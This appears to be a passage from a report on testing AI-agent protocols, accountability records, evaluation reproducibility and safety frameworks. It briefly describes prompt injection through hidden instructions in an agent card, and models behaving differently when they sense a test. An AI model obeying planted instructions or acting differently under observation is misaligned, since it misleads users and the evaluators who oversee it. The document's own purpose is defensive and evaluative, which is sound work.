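MCP's July changes show how this would work. The project renumbered an error code, which needs no analysis. It also tied stored credentials to the authorization server that issued them, which affects permissions, although existing work on OAuth may cover much of the analysis. The removal of sessions is harder to classify because it looks like housekeeping but could affect permissions. A server that needs to remember something between calls now gives the client a handle, which the client sends back as an ordinary argument. An analyst would want to know whether a client that obtained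 another user's handle could continue that user's work.

The case for analysis is strongest when an agent passes its user's authority to other agents. At the IETF session, Stephen Farrell objected that the authorization information is very complicated and that nobody has shown it can be handled safely. He suggested waiting for others to produce a proof of concept. Cullen Jennings agreed that some uses may have no reasonably secure solution today, but thought the IETF's rigor was a reason to do the work there. Either way, the analysis should come first, because a group that settles the message format before anyone has modeled the chain of permissions may have to change deployed software to fix flaws found later.

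The analysis should also cover a whole release. MCP's traceability files each cover one proposal, so they could miss attacks that combine features. The triple handshake attack on TLS, for example, worked only because three features that had each seemed sound were available together. MCP's review window opens six months before a release, which leaves time for a three-month analysis if the maintainers take proposals on permissions first.

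Formal analysis can't protect an agent from text that misleads its language model. An agent card contains descriptions and examples that go into the reading agent's prompt, and an attacker can hide instructions in them. A client may verify the card's signature correctly, follow every rule of the protocol, and still obey the hidden instructions. Finding out whether an agent obeys them requires testing the agent itself.

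## Testing accountability records for agents

When an agent has obeyed hidden instructions or misunderstood its user, someone has to work out afterward what it did. An accountability record is good enough if it lets an outsider determine which agent acted, for whom, under what permission, through which intermediaries, and with what result. The outsider may be an insurer, a court, or a bank handling a disputed payment, and may start months later, when the agent no longer exists.

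*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight. Her agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and she ends up with a business-class ticket she can't cancel. To claim a refund, she has to know which of the three agents went wrong. Each company may have complete logs of its own system, but they won't help her unless something connects her request to the ticket.

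### The records of one purchase

Suppose Nadia asks her assistant to buy a desk lamp. The assistant hands the job to another company's shopping agent, which orders the lamp from a shop. Each party signs the records it writes, so a reader can detect later changes to them.

| Record | Writer | Contents | Refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nadia's phone | 9:00: Nadia asks for a lamp costing at most $60 | |
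| 2 | Nadia's phone | 9:01: Nadia lets the assistant spend up to $60 until 6 p.m. | 1 |
| 3 | Assistant | 9:05: The assistant lets the shopping agent spend up to $60 until 5 p.m. | 2 |
| 4 | Shopping agent | 9:20: The agent orders a lamp for $54 | 3 |
| 5 | Shop | 9:21: The shop accepts the order and charges $54 | 4 |

An outsider can start from the shop's charge and follow the references back to Nadia. Records 4 and 5 identify the agent that acted, record 3 identifies the intermediary, and records 1 and 2 identify the person the agent acted for. Records 2 and 3 are both needed to establish the permission, because the assistant can't pass on more than Nadia gave it. Only record 5 shows the result from the shop's side.

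### The IETF's AUDIT session

The IETF held a 90-minute session on this subject, called Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), at its November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. The agenda included half an hour of open discussion on the scope and charter of a possible working group, and excluded presentations of particular solutions. The three use cases were an ordinary user, a company setting up cloud services, and records of audio and text conversations. There is no sign yet of a decision on whether to form the group.

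Kühlewind (2026) had first requested a session in May for *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, and the document's history shows that the IETF declined the request on 6 July. One objection at the time came from Thomas Fossati, who wrote in the mailing-list thread *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter* (2026) that he saw quite a lot of overlap with existing IETF groups, including the one responsible for OAuth.

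The agenda listed "Logging vs Auditing" as a topic, and Kühlewind and Birkholz explain the distinction in their architecture. An ordinary log records isolated events, such as "payment executed", without connecting them to what the user wanted, who approved it, or how the job passed between agents. An audit needs those connections, and it needs someone other than the agent to keep the records, since an agent's own account can't settle a dispute with a third party. Many companies already attach a tracing number to each request inside their own systems, but Brian Trammell said at the IETF's July session on agentproto that this works in closed environments, not open ones.

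The charter that Kühlewind and Birkholz proposed in May would have the group define a common format for the records and extend protocols such as OAuth to carry the information that links them. It excludes defining auditing policies or compliance frameworks, and it doesn't require implementations. Kühlewind's request described open-source work only as "potentially" involving logging frameworks, with the details to be determined. The format could therefore become a Proposed Standard before anyone had tried using it to read records that someone else produced.

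### What a reader finds in the draft's own examples

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose four types of record. Interaction records cover conversations and approvals, action records cover calls to tools and services, delegation records cover authority passed from one party to another, and authorization transition records cover changes in permission over time. The architecture includes a sample of each of the last three, all with the same tracing number.

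Read as one sequence of events, the samples describe a violation. An agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, but the user doesn't approve its permission to write to the calendar until 10:02. At 10:01 the agent gives a second agent permission to send email, though none of the records shows that the first agent had that permission. A sample access token also gives two different expiry times, a date in May 2026 and a count of seconds that works out to May 2024.

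The samples are described as placeholders, so these are errors in the illustration rather than the design. But a program that checked each record on its own would accept all three, because each is well formed. The problems become apparent only when someone tries to reconstruct the events.

The samples also leave out one of the five things an outsider needs: the action record includes the operation but not its result. No record identifies the organization that runs the agent, which an outsider would need if the agent had disappeared. It is also unclear whether the shop in Nadia's purchase would have to write any records. One passage assigns action records to the agent and separate "service records" to services, but the list of four record types doesn't include service records. A second team would have to guess, and an early test would give the editors a reason to settle the question before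 the format spreads.

### Competing drafts

Several other proposals address parts of the same problem. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends ways to use existing standards, including OAuth, to identify agents and control what they may do. *The Governance Audit Record (GAR) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) specifies a record of each agent session and a package of evidence for outside inspectors. The evidence is meant to show that a session followed two companion drafts, so it would be less informative about agents that use neither.

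According to W3C's *[MINUTES] CCG Atlantic 2026-04-07* (2026), the company Vouched demonstrated its own framework, MCPI, live. The framework issues credentials for delegation and generates audit trails. Like any reference implementation, MCPI doesn't show that someone outside the company could read the trail.

In *Mapping the Agentic AI Protocol Stack*, Edwards (2026) found no clear winner among the schemes for agent identity and delegation. The most downloaded, Cloudflare's Web Bot Auth, lets a website verify which agent is making a request, but doesn't cover whom the agent acts for or what it may do. Edwards runs companies in this field and has an interest in the gap, though the observation is easy to check. Because no scheme has won out, a single purchase may pass through parties that use different ones, and a record format that works only when everyone uses the same scheme won't be much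 use.

Sweeney (2026), who is building a delegation tool for shopping agents, raised a related objection on an IETF mailing list. Many shops have no OAuth server and recognize a customer only by a cookie, so they never see that an agent is acting for someone else. Sweeney asked for a form of evidence that works even for these shops.

### Why exchanging records is a weak test

In an ordinary interoperability test, the assistant's software would send record 3 to the shopping agent's software, which would store it and reply that it was valid. This would show that both teams put the same fields in the same places, which is worth checking, but it would not test most of what makes a record useful.

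Both programs take part in the purchase, so they already have the context needed to interpret the record. If the record omits the currency, the shopping agent can take it from the order it is about to place. Because both programs are running at the time, either can also request a missing detail from the other or look up a key on a live server. An insurer reading the record six months later can do neither. The programs also have no reason to distrust each other, whereas an outsider reads the records because somebody may be lying.

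The records should therefore be read by a third team that had no part in writing them and has only the logs, the specification, and the documents the specification depends on. That may be a lot of reading, because the architecture relies on about ten existing and draft specifications, according to the IETF's notes from a June 2026 meeting of the OAuth group. The test report should list them and mark which are unfinished, since a record that depends on a draft to be understood may become unreadable when the draft changes.

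### A test with independent writers and readers

The test needs two teams of writers, two readers and a test director who belongs to none of them. It can run as follows:

1. Teams A and B each build software for all four roles (phone, assistant, shopping agent and shop) from the specification alone.
2. The director runs 40 purchases. In 20 of them, A builds the phone and the shopping agent and B builds the assistant and the shop. In the other 20 they swap. Every record then refers to one written by the other team, except where a phone refers to its own.
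3. The director keeps a sealed account of what really happened and plants faults in 30 purchases, without telling the writers or readers which ones.
4. The director shuts down all the software, including the servers that publish keys.
5. Each reader receives the specification and the logs, answers the five questions for every purchase, and reports anything missing or improper. "Can't tell" is an allowed answer.
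6. The director compares the answers with the sealed account.

Forty purchases produce about 200 records, few enough for a person to work through by hand, and it is better if one of the readers is a person. If a reader has to ask a question, the director should log it without answering.

The planted faults cover five situations, with six purchases each.

**A record deleted from the middle.** Someone removes record 3. Record 4 still refers to it, so the reader can see that something is missing. References alone can't reveal every deletion, however. A stronger design numbers each writer's records and puts into each one a hash of the one before:

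hash of record *n* = H(contents of record *n*, hash of record *n* − 1)

Removing a record means the next hash no longer matches, but the writer can hide the deletion by recomputing all the later hashes and signing them again with its own key. Only a copy or receipt outside the writer's control would expose that.

Suppose Nadia returns the lamp, and the shop writes a sixth record showing that it owes her $54. If the shop later deletes that record, its hash chain ends one record earlier, and no other record refers to the deleted one. The other five records describe a normal sale.

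One test uses a false claim of authority. The assistant lets the shopping agent spend $100, although Nadia allowed only $60, and the agent buys a lamp for $75. The order is within the limit in record 3 but not the limit in record 2. A reader needs to apply the smallest limit and the earliest expiry anywhere in the chain. In a harder version, the agent buys two lamps at $54 each. Whether that breaks a $60 limit depends on whether the limit applies to each order or to the total, and if the specification doesn't define this, the two readers may well disagree.

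One test involves a shopping agent that has disappeared. Its keys have expired and its operator has closed the server. Someone reading its record must still verify the signature, which requires a stored copy of the key and proof that the agent signed before the key expired. The reader must also name whoever was answerable for the agent. According to the IETF's minutes of the July session, Naveed Ihsanullah argued that because sessions end and credentials expire, an audit is worth building only if it can identify who was responsible. He said the identity standards the proponents relied on provide credentials for running software but do not identify a durable owner. At the same session, Thomas Hardjono asked how agents' owners would be designated for legal liability and said that the American Bar Association was interested.

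In Sweeney's case, the shop writes no record. The reader has the shopping agent's claim that it placed an order but no confirmation, so the correct answer is that the result is unconfirmed.

A specification passes if both readers meet all of these criteria:

- They answer all five questions correctly for every purchase without a fault, and raise no false alarms.
- They report every deletion and identify whose log it came from. They don't have to recover the contents.
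- They name the record in which someone first claimed too much authority.
- They verify the vanished agent's records and name the organization answerable for it, without contacting anyone.
- They never present an unconfirmed result as a fact.

The pass mark is 100 percent because the director chose the faults and the specification is supposed to make them visible. An answer of "can't tell" counts as a failure, usually of the specification. A confident wrong answer may come from an unclear clause or a bug in the reader. Repeating an identical fault gives no new information when the reader is a program, so the director should vary the writer, the amounts and the order of events.

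The results might look like this, with invented figures:

| Situation | Purchases | Reader 1 correct | Reader 2 correct | Likely cause of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10 | 10 | 10 | |
| Record deleted from the middle | 6 | 6 | 6 | |
| Last record deleted | 6 | 0 | 0 | Nothing outside the shop shows that the record existed |
| False claim of authority | 6 | 6 | 2 | Reader 2 checked only the last grant in the chain |
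| Agent has disappeared | 6 | 3 | 3 | The owner field is optional, and only team A filled it in |
| Shop writes nothing | 6 | 6 | 0 | Reader 2 accepted the agent's own claim |

The format needs more than minor fixes, even though Reader 1 scored 31 out of 40 (78 percent) overall. The table shows that a shop could erase every refund it owed without either reader noticing. The editors should make the owner field mandatory and write the rule about limits into the text. To make deleted refunds detectable, they also need to change the design so that somebody other than the shop holds evidence of the record.

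### Privacy

Records that let an auditor trace Nadia's purchase can also let companies track her. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after the November meeting, Flanagan (2026) says that agent records may reveal what a person was trying to do as well as what she did. An instruction to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets the user to a job interview without her employer knowing reveals far more than a visit to an airline's website. Flanagan accepts that liability is probably the best reason to identify agents, but points out that a service can confirm that an agent has permission without knowing who gave it.

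Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the number linking the records also lets services link a person's activities, and that each company can see from the list of earlier participants who was involved before it. They suggest that a public log could hold only a hash of a conversation, with the text kept elsewhere, and that each service could see a different identifier for the same user. They also suggest that when a job leaves a company, the company could replace the list of participants with a code that only it can translate.

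These protections conflict with the independent-reader test. If the assistant's company replaces Nadia's identity with a code and then goes out of business, the reader can't connect the shop's charge to her. The better option, which Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest, is to encrypt the identifying details so that only a named auditor can read them. The shop can then keep the details but not use them. But someone has to choose the auditor in advance, and that auditor becomes an attractive target for thieves and governments.

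The director should run the main test with the privacy protections switched on, and then test the protections by giving a reader the records of two shops that served the same 20 customers, with names, addresses and payment details removed, and asking which customers match. Random guessing would get one match right on average, so a reader who gets 15 right has shown that the remaining details identify people. This matters less when Nadia buys a lamp, because the shop has her address anyway, but it matters a great deal for online advice or medical appointments.

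### Events that nobody recorded

The readers work only from the logs, so the test can't show whether the writers recorded everything. A log can also be readable but false, as P3P policies often were. Kühlewind and Birkholz state that their architecture does not handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude.

The simplest remedy is for both parties to keep a record of each step. When Nadia returns the lamp, the shop signs a receipt and sends it to her assistant, which stores it. The shop can still delete its own copy, but the assistant's copy would reveal the deletion. The second copy also protects against accidental loss. If each side loses one record in 20, both lose the same record only about once in 400, provided they don't use the same storage company. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a version in which agents send their records to each other's stores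 over their existing connection, but note that this requires more trust than an independent store would.

Records kept by both sides work best when the parties have opposite interests, as a buyer and a seller usually do. They are much weaker between the assistant and the shopping agent if one company runs both, or between the shopping agent and the shop if the shop pays the agent a commission. If the shop signs last, it could also take the payment and then withhold the receipt. Nadia's bank has its own record of the payment, and the specification should give readers a way to match it with the other records.

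A transparency log is a stronger remedy. An independent service accepts signed records, adds them to a list that nobody can delete from, and returns a receipt. Once the shop has registered the refund, it can't plausibly deny it. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend this for consequential records. The log doesn't help if the shop never registers the refund. If the log holds only hashes, a reader may not be able to tell which purchase an entry belongs to, but even a hash reveals that something happened at a certain time.

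Test purchases can measure omissions directly. An inspector buys things through ordinary agents, keeps private notes, and later asks the shop for its records. If the shop leaves out a fraction *f* of its transactions at random, the chance that *n* test purchases expose at least one omission is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If a shop fails to record 5 percent of purchases, an inspector who makes 60 test purchases has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing record. The shop must not be able to recognize the inspector's purchases. The inspector can also check whether the records that do exist are true.

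Testing the records doesn't make anyone act on them. Advertisers lost nothing by ignoring Do Not Track, and the charter proposed for AUDIT leaves policy and compliance to others. A contract can supply part of the incentive by requiring a company that can't produce its record of a disputed purchase to accept the customer's version, up to the purchase price. The shop would then lose $54 by deleting the refund record, and a shop that kept no records would lose every dispute.

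## Testing evaluations by having two teams build them

Developers publish evaluation scores as evidence of what an AI system can do. Other people can rely on a score only if a second team, working from the published description, would get roughly the same one. Two teams can check this by each building the evaluation from the description and running it on the same model. Their scores won't be identical, because a model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so the teams need statistics to judge whether a difference comes from chance or from a fault in the description.

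### The parts of an evaluation

| Part | What it covers | A detail that can change the score |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | The questions or jobs, with any files or computers they need | Whether a file the agent must download is still online |
| Prompt | The text that presents each task to the model | Whether solved examples come first |
| Tools | The programs an agent may run | How much memory and processing power they get |
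| Limits | Time, money, amount of text and number of attempts | Whether the clock runs while the agent waits for the model |
| Scoring | The rule that turns an answer into a pass or a fail | Whether a right answer in the wrong format counts |
| Model | Its version, its settings and the company that runs it | How much randomness the settings allow |

Suppose two teams build an evaluation from a description that gives the agent one hour per task. Team A counts every minute. Team B stops the clock while the agent waits for a reply from the company running the model, since the agent can't control how long that takes. Both teams have followed the description, but on a busy day those waits take up 20 minutes of the hour, so A's agent runs out of time on long tasks that B's agent finishes.

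Naming the model isn't enough either. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a body that links government AI institutes and similar offices, warns that the same model may have materially different capabilities depending on which company runs it. One company may round the model's internal numbers to save memory, for example, or limit inputs to a shorter length. Answers can also vary between runs even when the evaluator sets the randomness to zero.

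### Three versions of MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, with four answer choices per question. In 2023 the company Hugging Face used it in a public ranking of language models. Readers noticed that LLaMA, then the top model, scored far lower in the ranking than in its developers' paper.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the gap by running three implementations on the same eight models. They were the original code from the University of California, Berkeley, which LLaMA's developers had adapted; HELM, from Stanford University; and the Harness, written by the non-profit lab EleutherAI, which the ranking used. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

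| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

The largest LLaMA model lost almost 15 points under the Harness, and Falcon 40B rose from third place to first. The weakest models, which had scored about as well as random guessing (25 percent), gained seven to ten points.

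The prompts differed slightly. The Harness left out a sentence naming the subject and put the word "Choices" before the answers. The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The original code chose whichever of the letters A, B, C and D had the highest probability. HELM used the text the model would actually write next, so a model got no credit if an unrelated word was most likely, even if the right letter was more likely than the other three. The Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, such as "C. The second pharyngeal arch", which can depend on each answer's length and wording.

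HELM and the original code agreed to within 2.4 points on all eight models. A group that had only those two would have concluded that the description of MMLU was sufficient, but the third implementation showed that it wasn't.

EleutherAI's contributors then changed the Harness to match the original numbers. That made the ranking consistent with published results but didn't settle which method best measures what a model knows. Hugging Face suspected that restricting the choice to four letters helps weaker models too much. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) found that MMLU scores from different sources were still hard to compare. Stanford responded by publishing every raw prompt and prediction, so readers can see how each score was produced.

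The problem seems milder for current models on simple tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* found that developers' reported scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, match independent runs, even though several groups run the test with different prompts and randomness settings. Agent evaluations have many more parts, and recent evidence on them is less reassuring.

### Joint tests and replications since 2025

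In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reported on the largest exercise the International Network had run. For the cybersecurity part, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two openly available models on two sets of hacking puzzles, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks). The institutes all started with ten attempts per task, the same tools and the same limit on text, and then each varied a few settings.

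The institutes used one shared implementation of Cybench, written by a US government center, so this was not a test of independent builds. It did show how many faults a shared build can contain. In Intercode, 40 percent of one model's failed attempts and 13 percent of the other's showed signs of a problem with the simulated computer. In one task, neither model succeeded in any of ten attempts because the simulated computer couldn't reach a file on the internet, which the researchers could open in an ordinary browser. Another task's prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail.

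A second team that built the first task from the text might well have had a working connection, and its agents' successes would have exposed the fault. The wrong file name would have been harder to catch, since a team that copied the prompt would have copied the mistake, though one that had to create the files itself would probably have noticed it.

The exercise also showed that the same setting can affect models differently. The institutes set both models to the same temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. But one model was also restricted to the 64 most likely choices, which may explain why higher temperatures hurt it less. A description that gives only the temperature omits this restriction. The report also contradicts itself about the results, since its analysis says that Model E got worse as the temperature rose and Model F barely changed, while its closing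 list of findings swaps the two.

Outside researchers have checked Terminal-Bench, a test in which agents do jobs on a computer's command line, several times. Buchanan, Linderman and Re audited version 2.0 in *Benchmarks as Software*, using automated checks and a language model as reviewer, and found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. Some instructions were too specific, and some answer-checking programs were too loose. After repairs, the scores of 19 agents rose by as much as 12 points, but their order hardly changed. The defects therefore had little effect on comparisons between agents, but they could change whether an agent passed a fixed threshold.

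Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* found that scores on the same benchmark differed by 6 points between the most and least generous computing resources, which is often more than the gap between the leading models. The Terminal-Bench team has since run its tasks with ample resources to find limits that don't affect the result, and version 4.0 uses those limits.

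Official guidance has started to cover such details. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, open for comment until 31 March 2026, sets out voluntary practices for making evaluations valid, transparent and reproducible. The International Network built on that draft in July. It tells evaluators to keep full logs and to record the model version, the company running the model, the exact code version and every setting.

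The Network's guidance also comes close to recommending a second build. It advises evaluators to try a few tasks first, check that the results broadly match published scores, and investigate any large discrepancy. This check is a good way to detect a badly configured model, but a team that adjusts its build until the scores match may copy the first team's unwritten choices, as the Harness did with MMLU. A second team should therefore record its first results before it looks at anyone else's.

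### A setup error in a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into computer networks without human help. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes its new test, Zero Energy, as a company network that had passed a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

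*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) quotes AISI's explanation that a configuration error let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. AISI disclosed the error along with several other limits on its result, such as the absence of human defenders.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre had helped to review the network's security design, but a design review can't find a mistake that someone makes while building the network. A second team working from the same design probably wouldn't have made the same mistake. If that team had written its own configuration files, it could have exposed the error before running any model by listing every system that the starting computer could reach in each network and comparing the lists.

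AISI's main finding holds despite the error. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the newer models are more capable. It is uncertain whether they could have got past the outer systems without the error, and how much longer that would have taken. Rerunning them on a corrected second build would cost little compared with building it, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours.

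### A procedure for two teams

1. The authors give both teams the description and the task materials. Each team writes its own prompts, simulated computers and scoring program, and logs every choice that the text didn't settle. Both may use the same general software for sending requests and keeping logs, but not for anything the description covers.
2. Before running a model, the teams compare the files, programs and network connections available to the agent in each build. The editors investigate every difference.
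3. Both teams run the same model version with the same settings, through the same company and in the same week. They make five attempts at each task.
4. The teams exchange transcripts, which are complete records of what each agent did, and each team scores the other's.
5. They compare results task by task and trace each disagreement to its cause.
6. The editors correct the text, and a new team builds the changed parts.

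Step 4 takes little work because nobody has to run the model again, and it separates scoring faults from other faults. If two scoring programs disagree about the same transcript, the cause can't be the agent or its computer. In the fraud and data-leakage part of the joint exercise, Seah and colleagues found that their first scoring instructions for AI judges were inadequate. The instructions listed only ways to fail, and some safe outcomes still counted as failures. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks*, on a follow-up with South Korea, noted that people and automated judges may score differently because their opinions about a task and its context differ.

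The pattern of results often points to the cause:

| What the teams see | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The scoring programs disagree about one transcript | An unclear scoring rule, or a bug in one program |
| One team's agent meets missing files or failed connections | A fault in that build, or an unstated requirement |
| One team's agent keeps running out of time or text | An unclear limit |
| Both agents succeed on some attempts and fail on others | Chance |
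| Neither agent ever succeeds | A hard task, or a fault that both builds share |

In the example of the one-hour limit, A's agent would run out of time on the long tasks and fail them, while B's agent would finish them. The editors would find two entries in the logs about when the clock stops and add a sentence to the description.

Some evaluations aim to find the most a model can do, so evaluators adjust their prompts to get the best performance. The description of such an evaluation must also specify how much adjusting to do, or the scores will partly measure the teams' skill. The International Network recommends adjusting on one set of tasks and reporting results on another. Both teams must use the same split so they can compare their scores task by task.

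### How much difference is chance

Suppose a model succeeds on 60 percent of 500 tasks. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays by chance, is

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500) = 0.022, or 2.2 points

The difference between two independent scores varies more than either score does. If each score has a standard error of 2.2 points, the difference has a standard error of √2 × 2.2 = 3.1 points. When the true scores are equal, 95 percent of differences fall within about 6 points (1.96 × 3.1). If Team A gets 64 percent and Team B gets 60, the gap could easily be chance.

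That calculation treats the teams as if each had drawn its own 500 tasks from a large supply. In fact both ran the same tasks, so neither can have been lucky enough to get an easier set. Comparing the results by task takes this into account. With one attempt per task, the counts might be:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A succeeds** | 280 | 40 |
| **A fails** | 20 | 160 |

The 440 tasks on which the teams agree say nothing about which build is easier. If the builds were equivalent, the other 60 should split roughly 30 to 30. A split as uneven as 40 to 20 would happen by chance only about 1.3 percent of the time. With *b* tasks that only A's agent solved, *c* that only B's solved, and *n* tasks in all, the standard error of the difference is

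√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)² ÷ *n*) ÷ *n* = √(60 − 0.8) ÷ 500 = 0.015, or 1.5 points

The 95 percent margin of error is now 3 points instead of 6, so the 4-point gap is probably real. The 40 tasks that only A's agent solved are the right place to start looking for the cause.

Some of those 60 disagreements will still come from the model's own inconsistency. Seah and colleagues found that about half of the Intercode tasks (49 percent for one model, 57 percent for the other) succeeded on some of the ten attempts and failed on others. Repeated attempts help to separate this inconsistency from a fault in the build. If two builds give an agent the same chance of success on a task, the probability that it succeeds five times out of five in one and never in the other is at most 1 in 512, so chance would produce about one such split at most among 500 tasks. If the teams find 15, nearly all of them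 have a cause worth tracing. Five attempts is reasonable because the uncertainty in the joint exercise barely fell after the fifth.

Finding no significant difference doesn't show that two builds agree. With 40 tasks, as many as Cybench has, two independent scores near 60 percent could differ by about 21 points through chance alone, so the test would rarely detect a real difference. The teams should choose a tolerance in advance, such as 5 points, and require the difference and its whole margin of error to fall within it. In the example, the difference is 4 points give or take 3, which fails because it could be as large as 7. An even split of 30 to 30 would give 0 give or take 3 and pass. Even then, the teams should explain any five-to-nothing splits, because two faults in opposite directions can leave the totals equal.

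Setting tasks aside for adjusting prompts makes the test less sensitive. The International Network suggests, as a starting point, reporting on 20 to 30 percent of the tasks. With 500 tasks that leaves 100 to 150. At 100, the standard error of one score rises to 4.9 points, and two independent scores can differ by almost 14. (The Network adds that large test sets need not follow these percentages.)

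More complex methods can use all the attempts at once. NIST AI 800-3 applied statistical models to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. According to its abstract, the statistical models can also break down the sources of variation and estimate how hard each question is, which is useful to a reader who wants to know how a system would do on new questions of the same kind. The simple table of disagreements is usually enough for deciding whether two builds agree, and a reviewer can check it by hand.

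Statistics can't help much with a test like Zero Energy, which is effectively a single task. If the same model succeeds in every run on both builds, the reviewers should compare the routes it took. If it always skips the outer systems in one network and never does in the other, the builds differ in a way that the success rate doesn't show.

### Reproducible scores can still mislead

When two teams get the same score, they show that the description is sufficient to reproduce the test, but not that the test is valid, meaning that it measures what it is claimed to measure. The International Network notes that Appendix 3 of the safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to demonstrate both validity and reproducibility.

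A model may behave differently when something in the task suggests it is being tested. If a prompt asks the agent to "find a flag", as the Intercode prompts do, both teams will probably keep the phrase, both models will recognize a puzzle, and the scores will agree. According to the Network, evaluators should report any sign that a model has noticed the test, but a model that doesn't mention it may have noticed anyway. Two builds help a little if their computers look different. If the agent behaves well in a build full of files named "test" and badly in one that resembles a real office, the teams have accidentally learned something about the evaluation's validity.

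One result from the joint exercise was misleading even though other teams could have reproduced it. A model passed 8 percentage points more of the data-leakage tests in Farsi than in English, which looks like safer behavior. The Canadian institute's researchers examined the transcripts and concluded that the model was worse at operating tools in Farsi, so it started harmful tasks but failed to finish them. They expected the model to become less safe in Farsi as its command of the language improved.

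Prior exposure to the questions has a similar effect. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explained that the company was replacing its ranking partly because some newer models seemed to have trained on the test data or very similar data. Such a model gets a high score in every build that uses the same questions. A second build is better at exposing shortcuts that depend on one team's setup. An agent that finds a solution file left on A's computer won't find it on B's, and its score will drop.

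### Secret tests

A test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company may itself contain dangerous information. Publishing it would also let developers train on the questions, deliberately or not. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a program that uses data models can't have seen in advance, to get more objective results than public benchmarks give. But if only the people who wrote a test can read it, nobody else can rebuild it, and a fault like the wrong file name in Intercode could go unnoticed for years.

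An evaluation's developers can partly resolve this conflict by publishing the procedure (prompts, tools, limits, scoring rules and task format) and some harmless sample tasks, while keeping the real tasks private. Any outside team could then build the evaluation and compare scores on the samples. For a test of hacking ability, the samples might be old puzzles whose solutions are already public.

The samples can't be used to find mistakes in the private tasks, though, and nearly a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had defects. To check the private tasks, the evaluation's developers need a second team they trust to keep them secret, such as another government's institute, which already has security rules and people who can judge the material. That team should build a random sample of the private tasks and publish only the number it built, the number of disagreements and their causes.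 If 5 percent of the tasks had faults, a sample of 60 would very probably include at least one faulty task.

Each additional team makes a leak more likely. For the most dangerous material, such as working instructions for a weapon, an evaluation's authors may reasonably decide against a second build. A trusted outsider can still read the tasks and a selection of transcripts on the authors' premises. Anyone who publishes the resulting score should state that no second team has reproduced it.

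## Testing safety frameworks by having two assessors apply them

An evaluation score has consequences only if a document sets out what a developer must do at that score. Safety frameworks are meant to do this. The core of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is a table with four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage work people rely on them for, and one concerns AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research. For each threshold, the table lists the safeguards Anthropic plans to apply and stronger ones it thinks the whole industry should adopt.

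Anthropic defines the thresholds in ordinary language. For example, a model reaches the higher weapons threshold if it could replace a specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit from a few hundred people worldwide. Assessors can't determine that from a single test score. Anthropic writes that it can't yet say in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has passed a threshold, and that parties may differ greatly on what good risk assessment is.

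By contrast, ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is a management-system standard, so it covers how an organization runs its AI work. The organization must adopt an AI policy, name the people responsible, assess risks and effects on the public, audit itself, and correct what goes wrong. An annex lists 38 controls, and the organization must justify any it omits. An outside certifier examines documents, interviews staff, and issues a certificate that normally lasts three years. The standard puts no limit on what a model may be able to do, so one certified company could release a model that another would hold back.

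Neither document specifies software that has to interoperate. If two email programs implement a clause differently, a message fails and somebody complains. But when two companies interpret a clause of ISO/IEC 42001 differently, each writes procedures to match its own reading, and a certifier approves them. Nobody notices the difference because the two sets of procedures never have to work together.

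### The IETF's exemption for best practices

The IETF also publishes Best Current Practice documents, which it exempts from its staged track. Salz and Bradner explain that such practices generally make sense only for "full and immediate instantiation", not for a phased introduction. The process ends once the IESG approves the document.

This is reasonable for many IETF documents. Some describe how the IETF itself works, so only the IETF can apply them. Others recommend that network operators take steps that mostly protect other people, such as blocking traffic with forged sender addresses, so a trial by two operators would show little of the benefit.

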